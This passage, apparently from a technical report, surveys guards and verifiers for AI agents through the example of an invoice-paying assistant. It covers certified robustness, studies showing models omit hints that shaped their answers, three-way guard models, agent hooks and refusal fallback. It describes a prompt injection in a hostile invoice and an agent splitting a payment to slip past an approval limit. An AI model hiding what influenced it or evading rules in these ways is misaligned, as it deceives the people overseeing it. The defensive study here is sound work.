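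Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the wrapper estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound exceeds one half, the wrapper returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best version gave the right class with a radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the test pictures. The same classifier gave the right class with any radius for 67%.

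If a developer is worried about alterations of size 0.5, a check can accept a class with a radius of 0.8 and hold one with a radius of 0.1. Without the radius, the two results would look the same. High reported confidence can't inflate the radius, because the wrapper measures the radius from the classifier's answers, and the theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can still force the wrapper to abstain by altering a picture so that two classes become almost equally likely. Ordinary pictures rarely make it abstain. In the faster mode, which returns a class without a radius, the wrapper abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. In a payment system, a forced abstention would cause a delay, which is much better than a theft but could still be a nuisance if attackers can cause it at will.

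Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in 2019. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 pictures at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It instead trains a second network to predict how often each class would come up under noise, and a one-time calibration turns the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the classifier and claims to certify nearly ten times faster. It also reports that certified accuracy on a set of small photographs rose from 29.2% to 81.0% at the largest radius in its comparison. Such a large gain needs independent confirmation, especially because the method, unlike the 2019 theorem, relies on an approximation of the classifier.

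Abstentions can dominate the results. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared ordinary noise with noise shaped to match the threat when smoothing language models that look for attacks in network traffic. In one comparison, a gap of 60 percentage points in abstentions accounted for most of a 72-point gap in certified accuracy. On another set of traffic, the smoothed classifier was right only 30–42% of the time. A radius shows that small changes to the input won't alter the answer, even when the answer is wrong.

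The formula can't be applied directly to invoices, because adding noise to an account number produces a different account. But it is still worth returning the same kind of result, which is either an answer with a measured margin or an abstention.

### A writer and a verifier

Smoothing needs nothing from the classifier except answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft Research, ETH Zurich and two American universities, studies a design in which the procedure has to help the checker. The paper defines an AI system as something that learns a model from data and then computes a result from a prompt, a context and the model. It also defines a predicate, or true-or-false condition:

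`φ(prompt, context, result)`

This is true when the result is correct, useful and harmless. The paper holds that no program can compute φ, since nobody can define usefulness precisely enough for one. It can still serve in definitions and proofs, and it can be split into parts:

`φ = helpful ∧ harmless`

The symbol ∧ means "and". The paper then assigns each part to a different system. A "creative" system proposes a result meant to be helpful. A "boring" system receives the prompt, the context and the proposed result, and decides whether to accept the result as harmless. The user gets the result if the boring system accepts it, and an empty answer otherwise. The boring system has an easier kind of problem because it only has to recognize an acceptable result, not produce one.

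For the invoice assistant, "harmless" could mean that money goes only to registered accounts and never exceeds what the company owes on an order. "Helpful" could mean that honest suppliers get their money on time. The company can write down and test the harmless part without settling every question about good service. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) instead models most of the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness as a zero-sum conflict between two players, where one side's gain is the other's loss. That model describes the company and the thief well enough, but it doesn't fit an honest invoice, where the right payment meets both definitions.

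The split also allows a simple calculation. If the creative system meets its predicate with probability p₁ and the boring one gives the right verdict with probability p₂, the paper derives

`p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1`

for the probability p that the combination satisfies φ. With 98% and 95%, the combination succeeds at least 93% of the time. The calculation doesn't require the two systems to fail independently, which matters because language models tend to make similar mistakes.

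The proof is only a sketch, and it seems to miss a case. Suppose the creative system writes a program that does the job but also deletes the company's files. The program is helpful in the narrow sense, but the boring system rightly rejects it and the user receives nothing. Both systems have worked as required, yet the combination has failed unless an empty answer counts as a success. The bound therefore also requires that the creative system rarely propose harmful results. A similar result for systems under attack assumes that both parts are already secure, which is hard to achieve for any language model that reads hostile email.

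The paper's main conclusion concerns agents that write code. The creative system writes a program, and before it runs, the boring system must prove that it will obey a set of stated rules, called a constitution. For the honest invoice, the program might look up supplier 4417's account in the register, confirm that at least €1,840 is still open on order 20931, and pay that account. A verifier can check every path through such a program and prove that it never makes a payment without the lookup.

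Another program could produce the same payment by assembling the account number from scattered pieces of text. Even if that program is correct, the verifier may be unable to prove it. The paper concludes that the writer must supply enough structure, documentation and clear meaning for the verifier to check the program. Without that help, the boring system might have to be about as complex as the creative one. The paper accepts that this may be unavoidable, citing the impossibility result of Ball and colleagues.

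The writer and the verifier can cooperate without trust. If the verifier accepts only what it can prove, a writer that supplies no structure can't get its code accepted, and a false comment in the code doesn't change what the code does. Like any monitor, though, the verifier can't enforce a rule that the constitution leaves out.

### When the procedure returns false reasons

One objection is that an attacker who can corrupt a boolean can also corrupt a record, so a richer result only gives the attacker more fields to falsify. The sentence in white type might lead the model to list the supplier register, which it never consulted, among its sources and to report a confidence of 0.99.

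The objection holds for some fields but not others. A false payee still fails the register lookup, and an inflated amount still fails the comparison with the order, as long as the attacker controls neither the register nor the order.

No outside record can confirm the confidence field, because it is the procedure's report on its own workings. The sources field can be partly checked. Code can fetch order 20931 and confirm that it lists €1,840 of paper, but it can't determine from the record whether the model based its decision on the order or on the attacker's letter.

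*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often models report what influenced their answers. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest (35.5%) for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, and it was 53.9% for those that presented the answer as someone else's opinion. Chen et al. (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with the same kinds of hint.

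Where a model reports its reasons matters even more for a payment record. Reasoning models write a long draft, often called thinking, before the answer. Counting keywords, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the drafts but only about 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. Only the draft mentioned the hint in 55.4% of these cases, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. The answer therefore omitted the hint in about two thirds of the cases. A payment record resembles an answer more than a draft, so a company that keeps only the record may lose the draft, the most informative part.

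These figures are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. He also suggests that models recognize the hint and systematically suppress it in their answers, but a keyword count can't establish that, because answers are shorter than drafts and leave out many things. All of these results come from exam questions with planted hints. A model that has to fill in a field called "sources" might do better, or it might list the documents that should have mattered.

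Even a complete list of sources wouldn't show that the model had judged them well. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models judge a source largely by how its method sounds. Their scores for sources with impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of their scores for sources with valid ones, and letting the models reason first didn't help. The same weakness could lead a model to trust an invoice because it refers convincingly to an external audit. Ordinary code should therefore do the arithmetic, such as checking that the invoice's lines add up to its total.

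Asking the model again in a separate session may help a little. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at illogical steps that models took without any planted hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, reviewed its own answers in a new session, it flagged a step in all 13 that had a confirmed error, but it also raised false alarms on 40 others. Qwen 72B, an older open model, caught only three of its ten answers with confirmed errors. A reviewer that raises about three false alarms for each real error could choose cases for an employee to examine, but it couldn't decide payments alone.

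The experiments with hints also suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model's self-report. The researchers knew that a hint had mattered because the answer changed when they added it. The company can likewise run `approve` once with the supplier's letter and once with only the order and the delivery note. If the answer is "hold" without the letter and "pay" with it, the letter probably mattered, whatever the sources field contains. This check requires a second call to the model. It can also mislead, because a model may answer differently by chance, and because removing one of two letters with the same false claim may change nothing.

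Self-reports can still make a check stricter. If the procedure reports low confidence or adds a condition, the check can hold the payment. High confidence should never release a payment that another rule would hold. The company should also set the essential conditions itself, since a corrupted procedure can leave them out. An attacker could then use these fields only to delay payments.

Programming languages can keep the two kinds of statement apart. *Ghosts of Departed Proofs (Functional Pearl)* (Noonan, 2018) describes a function that merges two lists and works only if both are sorted the same way. The paper's sorting function returns the list with a special type that serves as proof of the sorting, and the merging function accepts only lists of that type. Only the library's own functions can create the type, so users can't put it on an unsorted list. The compiler checks the types before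 the program runs, so the proof doesn't slow the program down.

The company can define a type called `RegisteredAccount` that only the register lookup can create, and have `pay` accept nothing else. The model can write "account verified" in any field, but its text never has that type. The type is only as reliable as the lookup that creates it, so a false entry in the register would still produce a valid `RegisteredAccount`.

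A false reason can even help the company if code can test part of it. Suppose the record cites the register as the source of an account number that isn't in the register. The check then shows that the number is wrong and that something led the procedure to report a lookup that never happened. If the check can return only true or false, the company loses that information again.

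## Verdicts with more than two values

Like `approve`, the check that examines its record needs more possible verdicts than true and false. With more values, it could hold the payment, send a question to an employee or report which field is wrong.

### The reject option

The simplest addition is abstention, a result that means the check has not made a decision. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, trace the idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Researchers often call it the reject option, which is confusing because a classifier that abstains on an invoice hasn't ruled against it, and someone else still has to decide.

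Whether to abstain depends on what each mistake costs. Let a wrongly executed action cost 1,000, a wrong refusal 10 and a question to the user 2, and assume for now that the user always answers correctly. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, the expected costs are

`execute: 1000·p`

`refuse: 10·(1 − p)`

`ask: 2`

Executing is cheapest below p = 0.002, refusing is cheapest above p = 0.8, and asking is cheapest in between.

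| Probability of harm | Execute | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 9.99 | 2 | Execute |
| 0.0094 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.1 | 100 | 9 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1 | 2 | Refuse |

A check with no "ask" verdict has to switch from executing to refusing at about p = 0.0099, where either choice costs nearly 10. The second row is close to that point and matches the earlier example of a million inputs, which had 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. With these costs, executing all the flagged inputs would cost 95,000, refusing them all would cost 99,990, and asking about each would cost 20,188.

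More generally, if the three losses are E, R and A, asking has the lowest expected loss when p lies between A/E and 1 − A/R. If A, the loss from asking, is more than E·R/(E + R), about 9.9 here, asking is never worthwhile.

The lower threshold is hard to use because it requires distinguishing a 0.1% harm rate from a 1% harm rate. A detector's score is usually not a probability, and converting it to a reliable probability at such low rates takes thousands of labeled examples.

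### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

An attacker makes this harder by choosing inputs for which the estimate of p is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a classifier that may abstain can make few errors on inputs of any kind, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. The smoothing guarantee described earlier, by contrast, covers only small changes to an honest input.

Abstention alone doesn't achieve this. If the classifier accepts and misjudges even one input, an attacker can send that input a thousand times. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner examine a batch of unlabeled incoming inputs before it settles when to abstain. A thousand nearly identical invoices stand out in a batch even if each one looks ordinary. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

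1. Train a classifier h on labeled examples.
2. Search the same class of rules for a rule c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch.
3. Abstain wherever h and c disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, not counting inputs on which the classifier already abstains.

The proof assumes that the class contains the correct rule. That rule agrees with h on the training examples. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the correct rule would be a suitable c, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Honest inputs rarely cause abstentions, because they come from the same source as the training examples, on which the algorithm never abstains.

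With n labeled examples and a batch of n inputs, the share of errors in the batch and the share of honest inputs that cause an abstention are both at most

`ε = √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)`

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination.

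With d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, ε is about 2%. That allows roughly 20,000 errors in a million invoices, so if only 100 are forged, the classifier could miss every one and still satisfy the bound. Actual results may be much better, but the guarantee mainly helps against an attacker who floods the mailbox. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that for some classes the combined rate of errors and abstentions can't fall faster than √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples.

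If no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee gets weaker. When the best rule errs on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate much below the order of √η. If η is 1%, for example, the combined rate could be around 10%.

A company that pays its suppliers once a week already has a batch to examine. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest examining past decisions, which could reveal a new kind of fraud, but only after the company had paid. They warn that abstentions can affect some groups more than others. For example, suppliers whose invoices look unlike the training examples would wait longest for their money.

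### Safety Sentry

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) describe a small language model (4 billion parameters) that they trained to give one of three verdicts on each tool call: execute, ask or refuse. They argue that labeling actions only "safe" or "unsafe" confuses whether an action is harmful in itself with whether it suits this user's situation. Safety Sentry reads the user's task, the agent's earlier steps, any stored notes about the user's preferences and the proposed call. It returns a reason with each verdict, and a question for the user if the verdict is "ask".

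Fourteen patterns define the correct verdicts. The guard should execute simple reads and small, contained changes. It should ask when a payment has no amount, someone has only passed on another person's approval, a name matches two files, or the action is large and irreversible. It should refuse to leak data, steal credentials or destroy audit records, whoever claims to have approved it.

Two of the published cases resemble the invoice assistant's work. In one, a user wrote that "some say" a customer would wire $18,000 that day and wanted the agent to record the payment in advance. The call had all its arguments, but nobody had confirmed the transfer, and Safety Sentry returned "ask". In the other, a user wanted to cancel an invoice so that it would disappear from a report on overdue accounts, and Safety Sentry returned "refuse".

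The corpus contains 9,203 reviewed steps. Chen and colleagues collected 4,575 of them by running an agent on eight business applications, including an accounting system and a password manager, and adapted the rest from five public benchmarks. They used 7,767 steps for training and 1,436 for testing. Language models wrote the tasks for the eight applications, and two language models labeled every step. The researchers settled disagreements between the two and audited the whole test set. They reported 92% human agreement, so an accuracy much above 92% would mean little on this test.

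The model assigns probabilities p_E, p_A and p_R to "execute", "ask" and "refuse". A fixed rule then chooses the verdict:

`refuse, if p_R ≥ max(p_E, p_A)`

`otherwise execute, if p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ`

`otherwise ask`

Suppose the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The ratio in the second line is 0.67, so the guard executes the call if the threshold τ is 0.5 but asks a question if τ is 0.68. A developer can change τ without retraining the model. The τ that minimized the sum of needless and missed questions was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a system that tracks support tickets.

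This rule can execute an action even when the model assigns a high probability to "refuse". With probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, "refuse" is not the most probable verdict, so the rule leaves its probability out of the calculation. The ratio is 0.75, and the call goes ahead at τ = 0.68. If 0.40 were a true probability of harm, the costs in the earlier example would strongly favor asking. A company that pays invoices should probably add a rule to ask whenever p_R exceeds a small limit.

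The table gives results on the test set with τ = 0.68. A needless question is an "ask" for an action that the guard should have executed, and a missed question is an "execute" for an action it should have asked about. Each percentage is a share of the actions with the relevant correct verdict, which for needless questions is "execute".

| Guard | Accuracy | Correct refusals | Needless questions | Missed questions |
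|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 44.9% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 69.9% | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 asked the fewest needless questions, but it also executed more than half of the actions it should have asked about. The comparison favors Safety Sentry, which learned from thousands of examples labeled with the fourteen patterns, while the other models received only a short prompt describing the three verdicts. The results show that a small model can learn a particular set of rules about when to ask. Larger models might do as well or better with the same training.

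The 5.0% for missed questions also looks too low. When Chen and colleagues varied the agent software and the model proposing the actions, the rate ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%. It was highest for the combination that had produced the training data. A retrained version of the guard missed 16.0%. Overall accuracy varied less, from 88% to 91%.

Chen and colleagues kept one application, the email server Mailu, out of training. On the 198 Mailu steps, Safety Sentry was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference of nine steps. Safety Sentry failed to ask 7.7% of the necessary questions, compared with 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. It asked needlessly on 16.5% of the steps it should have executed, compared with 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

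Safety Sentry handled users' preferences much better than the other models. For example, the correct verdict on the same call was "ask" for a user whose notes required a password on any public link to a certain file, and "execute" for a user whose notes approved a link without one. On pairs of cases in which adding a note changed the correct verdict, Safety Sentry scored 88.4% without the notes and 87.0% with them, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. But an attacker who gets a false approval into the assistant's memory may also be able to turn "ask" into "execute".

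In one of the published errors, a colleague passed on a claim that the data-protection officer had approved giving him administrator rights. The correct verdict was to ask, but the guard gave "execute" a probability of 0.892. The white sentence in the hostile invoice makes the same kind of claim, so the company's invoice assistant would still need the register lookup behind such a guard.

### Verdicts in agent toolkits

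Developers can already use more than three verdicts. In Claude Code, a programming agent, they can attach a "hook", a program of their own that runs before each tool call. Anthropic documents four decisions that a hook can return, and a hook can also change the call's arguments. The invoice assistant could use them as follows:

| Verdict | What Claude Code does | Use for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Lets the call proceed | The account and amount match the company's records |
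| Deny | Blocks the call and gives the model the reason | The account isn't in the register |
| Ask | Shows the user a permission prompt that identifies the hook's source | A new supplier sends its first invoice |
| Defer | Stops the run so that another program can resume it later | The payment needs a manager's approval |
| Changed arguments | Runs the call with different values | The register's account number replaces the one on the invoice |

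If hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence, followed by "defer", "ask" and "allow". A company can therefore add a hook without weakening the decisions of its existing hooks.

"Defer" resembles the edit automaton that held a payment until its approval arrived. The paused session stays on disk for 30 days by default. However, Claude Code accepts "defer" only in runs without an interactive user, and only if the model makes a single tool call. If the model makes several calls at once, Claude Code ignores the verdict and applies its normal permission rules. A company that relied on "defer" to hold payments would therefore also need those rules to stop them.

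Changing a call's arguments can invalidate an earlier check, because that check approved the old values. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's server reviews the call the model wrote. If a hook then edits the call without returning a decision, Claude Code can deny the edited version, and the model may resubmit it for a new review. For payments, the company should likewise run every check on the final account number and amount.

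A reason lets the agent try something else. In Anthropic's example, a hook blocks changes to a settings file and gives the reason "Cannot modify .env files". The suggestions in MENTOR, described earlier, also helped agents finish their tasks. But a reason can also help an agent get around the rule. An assistant that learns payments above €2,000 need a manager's approval might split a €3,000 invoice into two payments, so the check has to add up the payments for each invoice.

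A hook can also crash and return no verdict. Claude Code lets the call proceed after many such failures unless the developer has set `onFailure: "block"`.

Even "ask" can be too coarse. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate language models that advise operators of industrial plants. It counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority, even if the model has misdiagnosed the fault. ADMITBench is a draft framework with two plant profiles, so it offers little evidence about performance, but the distinction is useful for payments because the company would send each kind of case to a different person. "Verify" could mean telephoning the supplier, "hold" waiting for a delivery note, and "escalate" going to a manager with a higher spending limit.

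### Handing the request to another model

A check can also pass the request to a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents this option for recent Claude models with safety classifiers that can decline a request. The application receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, often with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". For most of these models, a developer can have the request retried automatically on the model Anthropic recommends for that category, or name up to three models to try in order. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and then the refusal stands.

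Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its capability, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one declines. This helps honest users, since legitimate security work can trigger the "cyber" classifier. The response includes the name of the model that answered and marks the handoff.

That record also matters in testing. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supports the same fallback in Inspect, its toolkit for evaluating models. If testers turn it on, a score reported for Claude Fable 5 may partly reflect answers from Claude Opus 4.8.

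An application with a fallback model still has to handle refusals, because it gets the original refusal back if the second model is overloaded. Anthropic explains that a classifier's block and the model's own decision to decline both appear as a "refusal", and that the category identifies the classifier. A program that checks only for the word "refusal" can't distinguish the two. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the second model for about an hour, a change of state covered in a later section.

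The invoice assistant would gain little from fallback, because the second model would read the same hostile email and, if weaker, might be easier to deceive. Fallback makes more sense when a more capable answer would be more dangerous.

### Delay and unread approvals

Richer verdicts take longer to produce. Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds per step, on top of the agent's 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard 3, a larger model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds. Safety Sentry wrote 78 tokens on average, compared with three for Llama Guard 3. When a fallback model takes over a request that the first model declined, the user waits for both. Asking an employee may take hours, though that delay hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days.

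A greater danger is that people stop reading the questions. Chen and colleagues cite warnings from human-factors research, going back to 1997, that frequent prompts lead people to trust automation too much and ignore alarms. This is often called approval fatigue. Their own tests compared verdicts with labels and did not measure how well people answered the guard's questions.

The earlier cost calculation can include this problem. Let m be the share of harmful actions that the user approves anyway. Asking then costs

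`2 + 1000·m·p`

If the user approves 10% of harmful actions, the expected loss at p = 0.1 is 12 for asking and 9 for refusing. The range of p in which asking has the lowest expected loss shrinks from 0.002–0.8 to about 0.002–0.07. If the user approves 80% of harmful actions, asking never has the lowest expected loss.

Asking more often probably raises m. In the example with a million inputs, only one question in about 106 concerned a real attack, and an employee who has just approved 105 honest invoices may well approve the next without looking. If the guard asked needlessly in 16.5% of routine cases, as on Mailu, 1,000 routine steps would produce 165 questions. Raising τ to catch more doubtful actions could therefore reduce the number the employee catches.

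An "approve" button may work less well than a question that requires the employee to call the supplier on the number in the register and type in the last four digits of the account. If this raised the cost of a question to 5 but cut m to 1%, asking at p = 0.1 would cost 6, still less than refusing. Ordinary code should write the question from fields it has checked, because a model that has read the hostile email might repeat the email's claims.

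### What a refusal reveals

An attacker can also learn from verdicts. Suppose the company pays invoices automatically up to a secret limit and asks a manager about the rest. A dishonest supplier who notices which invoices are paid at once can halve the range of possible limits with each invoice. Ten invoices are enough to find a limit between €0 and €10,000 to within €10. A message saying that an invoice exceeds the €2,000 limit would reveal it immediately.

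Anthropic's refusal categories involve the same tradeoff. They help an honest developer work out what went wrong, but an attacker can use them to learn which classifier to evade. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Its help pages describe these attempts as coordinated attacks. The charges apply only to categories in which false alarms are rare, which currently excludes "cyber".

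Charging per request may discourage an attacker who has to send thousands of requests through a paid account, but it won't stop someone who emails forged invoices, because the company receiving them pays for the model that reads them.

The company can instead decide who receives which details. The full reason should go to the log and to the employee who reviews the case, while the assistant should get only what it needs to choose its next step. The supplier should get a fixed sentence saying that the invoice is under review. If the assistant writes its own replies, an attacker can email it and ask it to explain the refusal, so the company should also check outgoing mail for anything beyond that sentence.

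## A tested wrapper that translates threats before the model answers

Most of the wrappers described so far block, hold or limit an agent's choices. A wrapper can also give an agent a behavior its model lacks by changing what the model reads. In April 2026, five researchers published an experiment that compared such a wrapper with a prompt and with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. All the methods aimed to produce the same unusual response to threats.

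### Surrogate goals

Suppose the company and a supplier disagree over an invoice for €1,840. The supplier writes that it will spend €500 on adverts attacking the company unless the company pays. The assistant sometimes pays and sometimes refuses. If it refuses and the supplier carries out the threat, the supplier loses €500 and the company loses customers.

A surrogate goal is meant to prevent the company's loss. The developer makes the assistant react to a harmless threat, such as the supplier threatening to burn €500 of its own money, exactly as it would to the harmful one. If the supplier knows that both threats are equally likely to get the invoice paid, it has no reason to prefer threatening the adverts, and a small discount could lead it to threaten to burn the money instead. If the assistant then refuses, the supplier burns its own money and the company keeps its customers.

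Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann compares the added goal to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attacks away from what matters.

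The assistant's reactions to the two threats, burning money and running adverts, have to match closely. If it takes burning money less seriously, the supplier will go back to threatening adverts. If it takes burning money more seriously, the supplier has a stronger threat than before and can demand more. Baumann also wants the agent to respond to threats as it did before the change, so an assistant that would have paid 40% of the time should still pay 40% of the time. He concedes that a surrogate goal doesn't reduce what the agent loses by giving in.

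### Detect, translate, answer

The wrapper calls a language model up to three times. Each call starts with a fresh context, so the model receives only the text for that step.

1. **Detect.** The first call asks whether the text contains a coercive threat, whether the threat is literally to burn banknotes, and whether the banknotes belong to the person making the threat. All three answers must be yes.
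2. **Translate.** The second call rewrites the text so that the same person threatens something ordinary at the same cost. The model must leave everything else alone, including any evidence that the person is bluffing. In one example, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher raises a promotion budget by $300,000. In the translation, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would cost the author $500,000.
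3. **Answer.** The third call gives the translated text to the model with the agent's usual instructions, and the model decides whether to give in.

If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model answers the original text. With D as the decision procedure,

`W(x) = D(translate(x)) if detect(x), otherwise D(x)`

A language model's answers vary, so the aim is to match probabilities. Let s be the threat to burn money and o the ordinary threat that corresponds to it. If detection and translation are both perfect, translate(s) is the same text as o, and therefore

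`P(W(s) = give in) = P(D(o) = give in)`

If the wrapper detects surrogate threats perfectly, the agent responds to them as it would to ordinary threats, whether the model tends to give in or resist. The model doesn't need to understand surrogate goals. The wrapper also leaves every other input unchanged, so the agent responds to ordinary threats, and to everything else, as it did before.

The argument depends on running the three steps in separate contexts. If one call did all three, the model would still see the original threat and its own reasoning about banknotes when it decided. It might then conclude that burning money hurts nobody and refuse more often. With a fresh context, the third call includes neither. The researchers didn't test a single-call version, so they haven't measured whether separating the steps makes a difference.

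The separation costs extra computation. Every input needs a detection call before the answer, and a detected threat needs a translation call too.

### How the researchers compared four methods

The researchers built 101 scenarios, each with a harmful, a harmless and a pointless version of the same threat. In one, a restaurant owner has refused to buy a listing from a fraudulent business directory. In the harmful version, the directory's owners threaten to spread damaging rumors about him, and in the harmless version they threaten to burn the money that spreading the rumors would cost. In the pointless versions, the threat is to spend the money on something like baking pineapple pizzas. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them.

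In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made equal responses trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to harmful ones. The researchers therefore revised the agent's usual instructions, telling the models to ignore threats that don't harm the user and to give in to highly effective ones.

They compared four methods:

- a single prompt that tells the model to treat $1,000 burned like $1,000 spent on harming the user, with a list of short examples
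- fine-tuning on 69 of the scenarios, with the other 32 for testing
- the wrapper, with written instructions and examples for the first two steps
- the wrapper with a translation step fine-tuned on 71 scenarios and tested on the other 30

The fine-tuning examples also included ordinary threats, to keep the model's responses to them the same, and pointless ones, which the model learned to refuse.

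For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers and compared how often the model gave in to the harmless threat under each method with how often it had given in to the harmful one before. Chance alone makes two such samples differ. If the true probability is 50% in both cases, the squared difference between two samples of 20 averages 0.025, which would look like a gap of about 16 percentage points. They therefore subtracted the part that chance would explain:

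`(x̄ − ȳ)² − s²ₓ/n − s²ᵧ/n`

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two shares of answers that gave in, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are the sample variances, and n is 20. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can fall below zero when the two behaviors are nearly the same. A true value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points between the two shares.

The researchers also tested for side effects. A method might make the model give in to pointless threats, or make it so averse to burning money that it campaigns against an art installation in which banknotes burn. To test for the second problem, they used 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. They also ran standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness.

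### Results

The single prompt did worst on nearly every measure, and both versions of the wrapper did better than it. Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, but the wrapper came close and had fewer side effects.

| Method | Match between harmless and harmful threats | Change when money might burn without a threat | Knowledge, mathematics and programming scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | Large drop for Claude 3 Opus, none for GPT-4 |
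| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or no change |
| Wrapper | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model | Little or no change |

The third column is approximate because it converts squared differences into points. The fine-tuned models also received the single prompt in that test, so the prompt may account for part of their 9 points.

On ordinary threats, the estimates for fine-tuning and the wrapper were below zero, so neither caused a measurable change, while the single prompt changed the responses considerably. On pointless threats, fine-tuning and the wrapper both did well, and the prompt's effect varied from model to model. The drop for Claude 3 Opus seems to have come mostly from refusals. GPT-4 kept its scores on those tests, but with the single prompt it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality.

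Fine-tuning worked better with training examples from the model itself than with examples from GPT-4, although GPT-4 was the stronger model. This gives developers some reason to start from a model's own answers when they want it to keep its habits and apply them to one new kind of threat.

The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, so it is the only model with results for every method. It often refused to do the wrapper's translation step, probably because that step involves writing a threat, and it produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The comparison between fine-tuning and the wrapper therefore rests on only those 55 scenarios and on test sets of about 30.

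The tested models are also old. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, and the fine-tuning was done in April 2024, two years before publication. Current models may follow the single prompt much better, which would narrow the gap. The argument for the wrapper doesn't depend on the model's age, since a perfect translation gives equal responses with any model.

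### Translating the answer back

In all 101 scenarios, the model could only give in or not give in. Each answer means the same for both threats, so the wrapper could return it unchanged. This is a rare case in which a result with two values makes a wrapper easier to build. With a richer set of actions, the wrapper would need a fourth step that translates the answer back:

`W(x) = back(D(translate(x)))`

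Suppose the supplier threatens to burn €500, and the wrapper turns this into a threat to spend €500 on adverts. The assistant can return a record with several fields, like the richer result for invoices described earlier. It offers half the disputed sum and prepares for the worst:

| Field | Answer to the translated threat | After translation back |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Offer a settlement | Offer a settlement |
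| Amount | €920 | €920 |
| Condition | The supplier places no adverts against the company | The supplier burns no money |
| Message | "We will pay €920 if you cancel the adverts." | "We will pay €920 if you keep your money." |
| Precaution | Reserve €200 for adverts in reply | ? |

The first two fields stay the same. The next two need the reverse substitution, so the wrapper has to keep a record of what it replaced. If it fails to translate the message, the supplier would receive a letter about adverts it never mentioned, and would learn which harmful threat the company takes seriously.

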